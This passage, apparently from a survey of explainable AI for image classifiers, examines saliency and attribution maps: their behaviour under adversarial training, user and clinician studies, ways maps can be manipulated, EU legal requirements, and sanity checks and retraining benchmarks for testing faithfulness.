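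The disagreement may be due partly to the data. If someone has identified a cue that agrees with the class in 98% of images, a repair can target that cue. A change from photographs to sketches alters many things at once, so there may be no single cue to remove. Tuning could also explain part of the disagreement. Delzer and Bender chose their original networks by ordinary validation accuracy, but most of the repaired ones by average accuracy over the groups. They did not report how much ordinary training would have gained from the same choice of settings and the same group labels, so some of the improvement may come from selecting networks with better information.

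### Adversarial perturbations and legible gradients

Researchers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are calculated to make the network fail but are too small for people to notice. A new scanner usually changes images much more, but those changes aren't designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. Resistance to one kind of change therefore doesn't imply resistance to the other.

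The standard defence is adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst image within a small distance ε of each training image:

min_θ average of max_δ ℓ(*x* + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

At each training step, the software searches for a harmful δ by moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, as Stock and Cisse did to choose their example images, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. For small ε,

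max_δ ℓ(*x* + δ) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + ε Σᵢ |∂ℓ/∂*x*ᵢ|

so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the gradient at every pixel.

Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to read. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that they follow recognisable edges and parts of objects, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. A linear classifier shows why this could happen. Suppose each pixel *i* averages +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. A positive weight *w*ᵢ then adds *w*ᵢμᵢ to the average margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. An attacker can take away *w*ᵢε, which leaves

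*w*ᵢ (μᵢ − ε)

If μᵢ is less than ε, an attack can take more from the margin than the pixel adds, so adversarial training pushes the pixel's weight towards zero. Suppose an image has 10,000 faint pixels with μ = 0.01 and 100 strong ones with μ = 0.3, all with a weight of 1. Their margin is 100 + 30 = 130. With ε = 0.03, an attack removes 303 and leaves −173, so the classifier fails. With only the strong pixels, the margin is 30 and an attack leaves 27. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so its map changes from 10,100 equally bright pixels to the 100 strongest. This account is only approximate for a deep network, where the gradient varies from image to image, but adversarial training still discourages reliance on faint evidence.

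A map can be clearer without being more faithful to the classifier. In the example, both maps show exactly what their classifiers respond to. The first looks like noise because its classifier uses thousands of faint pixels, and a method that cleaned up the map would hide this.

A legible gradient does not prove that a network is robust. Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every class score changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but it changes the gradient of each class score by ∇*g*(*x*). With a suitable *g*, the gradient map could show a neat outline of a dog, whatever the network uses to classify the image. This trick affects only maps of the class score, because the gradient of a probability would not change. Attackers can also distort a map by altering the image, which is a concern mainly when someone audits a single decision.

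Adversarial training doesn't remove large spurious cues either. If a white hospital tag changes pixel values by 1 and ε is 0.03, the tag keeps 97% of its effect on the linear classifier under attack. Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeder cue in an adversarially trained network.

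## Understanding and auditing single decisions

A network may generally rely on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, but the feeder may not have determined its label for a particular photograph. Someone auditing a single decision, such as a doctor reviewing the output for a patient, needs to know whether the output is right, which evidence produced it, and what would have changed it.

Evidence can contribute to a network's score without changing its decision. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia when its score exceeds 2, and the score is the sum of evidence from the lung and evidence from a hospital tag. Anna's X-ray gets 1.5 from the lung and 1 from the tag, and Ben's gets 3 from the lung and 1 from the tag. The tag adds the same amount to both scores, but erasing it would reverse only Anna's diagnosis. These numbers don't establish whether Anna or Ben has pneumonia, which would require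 another test or a better reader of X-rays.

An attribution map shows only where in the image the network found evidence for its decision, not which property it used there. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that maps for dog photographs often highlighted a rough region of the body but not a specific feature that might explain the label. A counterfactual explanation can be more specific because it shows what had to change in the image to change the decision.

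### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Half of them saw photographs from ImageNet and half from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that maximizes the class's score. Others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, with similarity measured using the network's last convolutional layer.

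One group saw a map from a separate program that outlines the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. If an attribution map helps because it contains information about the classifier, it should help more than this map. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
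| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, so there is no sign that information about the classifier helped. People did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM. On the dogs, they did significantly worse with either the similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

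The test images were unusually hard. Only a third had correct labels, a third had labels that were ordinary errors, and a third contained adversarial perturbations. Participants didn't know these proportions, but rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group that judged dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for natural images in their usual proportions. A rule that accepts a label when the confidence is at least 55% was right for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs. People who saw the confidence score were right for 84.8%, and people who also saw a map did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule, or 2 to 4 points better than people who saw only the score. The people who did better with a map include the group whose map did not depend on the classifier. On natural dog photographs, the corresponding rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with maps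 did worse than the rule, while those with similar training images reached 82.9%.

Even among machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM maps made 68.0% correct decisions, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar images. With so few people this is weak evidence, though it agrees with the larger ImageNet study. Similar images probably help because they let people check the label against other members of the class, but they don't show which part of the photograph produced the label.

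*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked at a wider range of explanations, including those from three networks designed to be interpretable, in 19 studies with 950 participants. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training set. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers usually hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

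In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds, in per cent.

| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose the correct class when the network was right | Chose the correct class when the network was wrong |
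|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

With Grad-CAM, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. When they used four maps to choose the correct answer, they did well if the network was right but no better than chance if it was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help. They also identified the network's own answer 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong, so they may have favoured the map that looked best.

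Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. Participants did trust many wrong predictions, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the results do not show that the explanations caused this trust. Participants may just have tended to say yes, although that tendency would less easily explain the low accuracy in the four-way task.

BagNet's results also show that people may learn little from a map even when it describes the computation exactly. The network predicts the class whose map has the largest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most evidence. They did so in 50.4% of the cases where the network was right and 30.0% of those where it was wrong.

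### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might do better than volunteers judging unfamiliar birds. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

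The clinicians judged two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 of them to see image-based explanations along with the predictions. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
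|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the harm, but they clearly didn't prevent all of it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the model despite this clue, much as the SmoothGrad users in the 200-person study of planted cues remained undecided after a warning.

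One possible reason is that a highlighted bone doesn't show that the model is responding to age. To infer that, a clinician has to notice the bone, think of bone density, connect it with age and conclude that the model should not have used age, while diagnosing a patient.

Maps also added little in a study of more specialised doctors, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated it as one of only eight studies (15.7%) with a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The last difference was not statistically significant, and some of the gains might have come from seeing the same scans again, because the conditions followed one another.

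People often like explanations more than these results justify. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, but a survey can't show whether their decisions improved. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations higher than LIME and LRP for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Participants in the bird studies said they would give up some accuracy for explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

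### When the map and the radiologist disagree

A hospital might check whether a saliency map marks the diseased area, rather than whether it improves decisions. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Other radiologists drew a second set of outlines to show how closely experts agree with one another.

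The researchers turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then computed the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

If the radiologist's outline covers 100 pixels, the map's outline covers 300 and the two overlap in 80, the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. They also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside the radiologist's outline.

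Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second set of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. But Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines better than the second set of radiologists did for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Experts' outlines can also differ a great deal, and the radiologists' highest average overlap for any finding was 0.72.

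Some of the mismatch follows from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Saporta and colleagues describe maps of 14 by 14 cells stretched over images that are usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels wide. If a square lesion 100 pixels wide lies inside one cell and the map marks exactly that cell, the IoU is only about 100²/143² = 0.49. This fits their result that the maps did worse on small or irregular findings.

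Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match can come from a faithful map of a network that uses the wrong evidence, an unfaithful map of a network that uses the right evidence, or faults in both the map and the network. For example, the network detected medical devices such as tubes and wires very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the average overlap was only 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357. The coarse grid may have blurred a thin tube, or the network may have used something else that tends to accompany such devices.

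The network and the map may also both be sound. Radiologists often judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A network that did the same would need the edges of the ribcage, so a faithful map would extend well beyond the outline of the heart.

A good match can also mislead, because a plausible map may not show what the network used. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which people see a map highlight the object they would have used and assume that the network used it too. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM agreed with where radiologists looked about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. The maps could resemble the radiologists' attention in this way even if the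 network used different evidence.

An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by altering the image. If removing the lesion leaves the score unchanged and removing the tag lowers it, the network relied on the tag, regardless of what the map highlights.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

An auditor also has to consider whether someone has tampered with the explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes δ to an image *x* that leave the predicted class alone but change its attribution map *I* as much as possible:

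max_δ *D*(*I*(*x*), *I*(*x* + δ)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and the same predicted class

*D* measures the difference between the two maps. Depending on the attacker's aim, it can measure how much attribution the map's brightest pixels lose, how far the map's centre shifts, or how much attribution is concentrated in a chosen region. The software changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases *D* and repeats this up to 300 times. It then selects the image with the largest *D* from those that still have the same label. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its derivative is zero within each region and can't guide the search. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with a smooth function during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network.

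The attack worked on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP. In the examples shown, the photographs looked the same and kept their labels, but the maps shifted to highlight areas that people would not consider important. The attack also changed the ranking of influential training images, so explaining a decision with training examples instead of a map doesn't remove the problem.

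Altering an image to change its explanation map can also change the class scores, even if the predicted label stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the map can be changed while the network's whole output stays nearly constant. They made one map display text stating that the explanation was manipulated.

A function of two pixels shows how this can happen:

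*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(*x*₁, *x*₂)

At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the attribution goes to *x*₁. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so changing each pixel by 0.01 has moved all the attribution to *x*₂. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same result, because the larger pixel stays larger along the whole path. The Shapley values change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505, because they average over both orders of adding the pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues trace this weakness to the geometry of the network's output and propose ways to make explanations more robust.

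Such an attack requires someone to alter the image, but a company that supplies both the network and the explanation can alter the network instead. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that an owner can train a network to produce almost any desired explanation. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The network's outputs on that part do not determine how the outputs change in directions that lead away from it, but gradient maps include those directions.

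Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in real images, and replace a class score *f* with

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 100(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The added term is zero for every real image, so predictions and test results don't change. But the gradient rises by 100 at one pixel and falls by 100 at the other. With enough such terms, the owner could make the gradient map show a reassuring pattern on the lung. Unlike adding the same function to every class score, this change can also alter maps of the probability.

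Methods that hide parts of the input can also be fooled. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real data but gave harmless answers to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. They used tables of personal data, but the same strategy could work on images, because a photograph with grey patches is easy to recognise as artificial.

If the audited company supplies the map, the map alone is weak evidence. Even without an attack, the company can choose the method, baseline and colour scale that give the most favourable picture. An independent auditor needs the original image and access to the network to compute several kinds of map and test edited versions of the image. The edits should look realistic, because a network built to deceive may behave differently on obviously artificial images.

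### Networks designed to be interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argued that people should use models they can understand directly. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the network must be wrong about it somewhere, and that a completely faithful one would make the original network unnecessary. She also objected that a map of which parts of an image influence a network doesn't show how the network uses them, and that maps for a correct class and an absurd one can look very similar.

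Rudin disputed the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of previous convictions, where short rules can be as accurate as complicated models. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so for images her claim depends on finding a network design that is both interpretable and accurate.

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Rudin helped develop, is one attempt. It learns a set of prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training image. For a new image, it finds the region whose features are closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance *d*² into a similarity:

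similarity = ln[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + 0.0001)]

The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities between parts of the image and prototypes. If a gull's head has a squared distance of 0.1 from one prototype and its wing has a squared distance of 1 from another, the similarities are 2.4 and 0.7. With weights of 1, they add 3.1 to the score. A user can check both comparisons by eye, which an ordinary attribution map doesn't allow.

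This works only if the network's similarity scores agree with people's judgments. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.06 between people's ratings and ProtoTree's. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but neither was statistically significant. Their p-values correspond to about ten data points each, so they don't rule out moderate agreement. The explanations can also be long. ProtoPNet used 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species, and ProtoTree had 511 decision points, so Kim and colleagues showed participants a simplified version.

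*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these studies misjudged prototype networks because they relied on unreliable, fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and assumed that every prototype makes sense by itself. The studies also divided the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values, which the networks themselves don't do. The objections to the ratings are reasonable, but an explanation that needs thousands of prototypes and their numerical values to be accurate may be too complicated for someone who has to review a decision quickly.

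B-cos networks take a different approach, which makes the attribution map an exact summary of the computation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the weighted sum in each unit with

B-cos(*x*; *w*) = (*ŵ* · *x*) · |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(B−1)

Here *ŵ* is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(*x*, *ŵ*) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. A larger B reduces the output more strongly when their directions differ. During training, this encourages the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task, so the weights are easier to recognise when displayed.

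For a given image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network's output is **W**(*x*)*x*, where **W**(*x*) is the product of these matrices. The networks have no bias terms, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score. Böhle and colleagues built versions of common convolutional networks and vision transformers this way, and the best correctly classified over 80% of ImageNet images. They report accuracy similar to the ordinary versions, which supports Rudin's claim that networks can be made interpretable without losing much accuracy.

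Still, an exact summary of the sum doesn't show what would happen if the image changed, so an auditor who wants to know what would have changed the decision must test changes to the image. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. In that summary, the first input contributes all 1.8 and the second contributes 0, yet changing the second input to 0 would raise the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

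Retraining a network in one of these forms is practical for a company that hasn't chosen its design yet, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who must explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, agrees with Rudin that explanations added after training are not generally a reliable way to justify decisions, though clinicians in a survey the paper mentions wanted them for that purpose.

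### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which is not binding in itself.

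In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right in a case about a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

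An attribution map would probably not meet this standard by itself. It can suggest which part of a photograph mattered, but it doesn't explain how the network used that part or what change would have altered the result. A tested counterfactual comes closer to meeting it. If a doctor makes the final diagnosis, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, although in 2023 the court extended them to scores that the decision-maker relies on heavily.

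The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it.
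- Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some biometric systems. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

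The date for Article 86 is less clear because the article is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and the European Commission's Omnibus proposal also postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk. If the final text kept that arrangement, the right to an explanation will have little practical effect before December 2027. Most networks that read X-rays are high-risk because they are medical devices, not because Annex III lists them, so Article 86 would usually not give patients this right.

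None of the three articles mentions attribution maps. A provider could offer one as an interpretation tool under Articles 13 and 14, and Article 14 refers to such tools. But the oversight has to be effective, and the clinicians followed the biased model despite its explanations, which suggests that adding a map may not be enough. A map would be even less adequate under Article 86, because it doesn't show the person whether the organisation followed the network's output, checked it or combined it with other evidence.

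## Testing whether a map reflects the network

An auditor can rule out tampering by computing a map independently, but the map may still have little to do with the network. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers can't check a method's output against it. Instead, they erase what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, or remove the highlighted pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. They also build artificial images for which they think they know the correct map.

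### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of a trained network should depend on what the network learned, and designed two sanity checks to test whether it does.

In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and computed a new map after each step. For Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including SSIM and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

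The second test compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The new network was trained until it classified over 95% of its training images as labelled. It could do this only by memorising them, and its accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. The test used only MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

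The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually identical maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age from bones and for the same network with random weights. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit.

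Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original maps stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. Suppose four pixels have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the gradient is 1 at each. Gradient times input then gives the same four numbers. If randomization changes the gradient to 1, −1, −1 and 1, the map becomes 0.1, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.9. The absolute values haven't changed, so their rank correlation is 1, but the signed values have a rank correlation of 0.2. With random signs at thousands of pixels, the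 signed correlation would be close to 0. The methods therefore respond to the network, but displaying absolute values can hide this.

### Edges and reconstructed images

An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A map that neatly outlines a gull is therefore not evidence that the network used the gull.

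"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces part of the similarity between gradient maps and the output of an edge detector to convolution itself. It analyses a network with a single three-by-three filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. As the filter moves, each pixel passes under all nine weights, and the pixel's derivative is the sum of the weights that cover it at positions where the ReLU is active. Suppose every row of the filter is −1, 0, 1. In an area of even brightness, the ReLU is in the same state everywhere, so the derivative includes either all nine weights or none, and is 0 in both cases. Near a vertical edge, only some positions are active and the sum can differ from 0, so the gradient map can show the edge even though the filter has learned nothing about the object.

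Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation goes further and partly reconstructs the input image. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 1 and 0. The filters (1, 2) and (1, −2) both respond to it, since each gives a sum of 1. Suppose also that the network has two copies of each filter, one that raises the class score and one that lowers it by the same amount. In the ordinary gradient, the copies cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones, leaving

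(1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0)

which is the patch again, only brighter. Random filters that respond to a patch all have something in common with it, while their other components average out.

Nie and colleagues proved that, in a network with one layer of random filters, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whatever class the user chooses. They estimate that around a thousand filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights are enough to reconstruct the image closely. Small filters are essential to this result. In a fully connected network, where every unit has a weight for every pixel, 70,000 units reconstructed a 64 × 64 image less well than 64 convolutional filters.

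A trained network recovers only part of the image, because its early filters respond to features such as edges but not to uniform areas. Nie and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 and a photograph of a panda. A tiny adversarial perturbation made the network label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. It also looked nearly the same when they randomized the weights of the final, fully connected layers and kept the trained convolutional layers. The guided backpropagation map therefore contains some information about the convolutional filters, but very little about how the network chose the class.

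### Objections to the randomization tests

A map may also stay the same because it is correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a good map of almost any network might highlight it. They think the same could be true of ImageNet photographs with one object in the centre.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of five classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the examples they show, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the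 maps of a random network highlighted both photographs. This held for both the gradient and guided backpropagation, so both methods passed.

Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps rather than similarity scores, and they didn't repeat the test with shuffled labels. Their result is also compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. If training on the paired photographs made the convolutional filters unresponsive to baboons, guided backpropagation would leave the baboon out of its reconstruction. The map could then show which features the network responds to in general without showing which class those features support.

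Whether a method passes the randomization test can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a variant of guided backpropagation to several networks that draw boxes around objects, and identified only one, labelled FRN, as failing the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to the similarity measures. One factor of the SSIM between two map patches *A* and *B* is

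(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, identical patches give 1, while unrelated noise gives 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that produces pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect result. This helps noisy gradient maps and puts smooth ones at a disadvantage. In the 2018 experiments on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM values were in fact as high as those of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on which measure one uses.

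Binder and colleagues also question randomizing the later layers first. While only those layers have random weights, the earlier ones still determine which parts of the image reach them. If the earlier layers filter out the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave it dark whether or not the later layers are trained. Strong signals also tend to remain strong. Suppose one unit's output is five times as large as another's, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight drawn from the same normal distribution centered on zero. When the larger output makes a positive contribution, the smaller output's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

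Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore have changed little, and a test that demands the greatest possible change would favor less faithful maps. The researchers conclude that the tests can show whether randomization affects a method's maps, but not which of two passing methods is better.

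A method that fails the test is unsuitable for questions about the model, provided that the correct map should have changed. If its maps look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, they can't show what the network learned. But passing the test doesn't show that a method is faithful. A program could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and fill the map with its output. The map would change completely with the weights without explaining anything about the network.

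*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly treats the test as a bare minimum. Other papers give it more weight. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces an explanation method for convolutional networks, describes the test as a way to validate whether a method can be considered reliable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between maps before and after randomization and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

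### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks the order of the pixels more directly. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first, usually by replacing them with a constant colour, and records the class probability or the accuracy after each step. The faster this value falls, the better the map. If removing the top 10% of pixels lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.88 to 0.30 for one map but only to 0.70 for another, the first map's top pixels seem more important to the network.

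Binder and colleagues used a gentler version that replaced patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This reversed the ranking from the randomization test, which led them to question that test. But guided backpropagation could do well simply because blurring an object's edges makes it harder to recognise, whichever class the map was meant to explain.

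The main problem with deletion, as with occlusion, is that the network was never trained on images with holes in them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters. A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, and replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

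### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the maps have identified the information needed for the task, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and compared the maps with two rankings that don't depend on any network, one random and one from an edge detector.

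The table shows accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels. Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. Lower values are better, except in the first row.

| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
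| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than ranking pixels at random, and ordinary SmoothGrad was often worse still. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest was 65.0% accurate, almost as accurate as one trained on complete photographs. SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, here applied to the gradient, did far better than anything else, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

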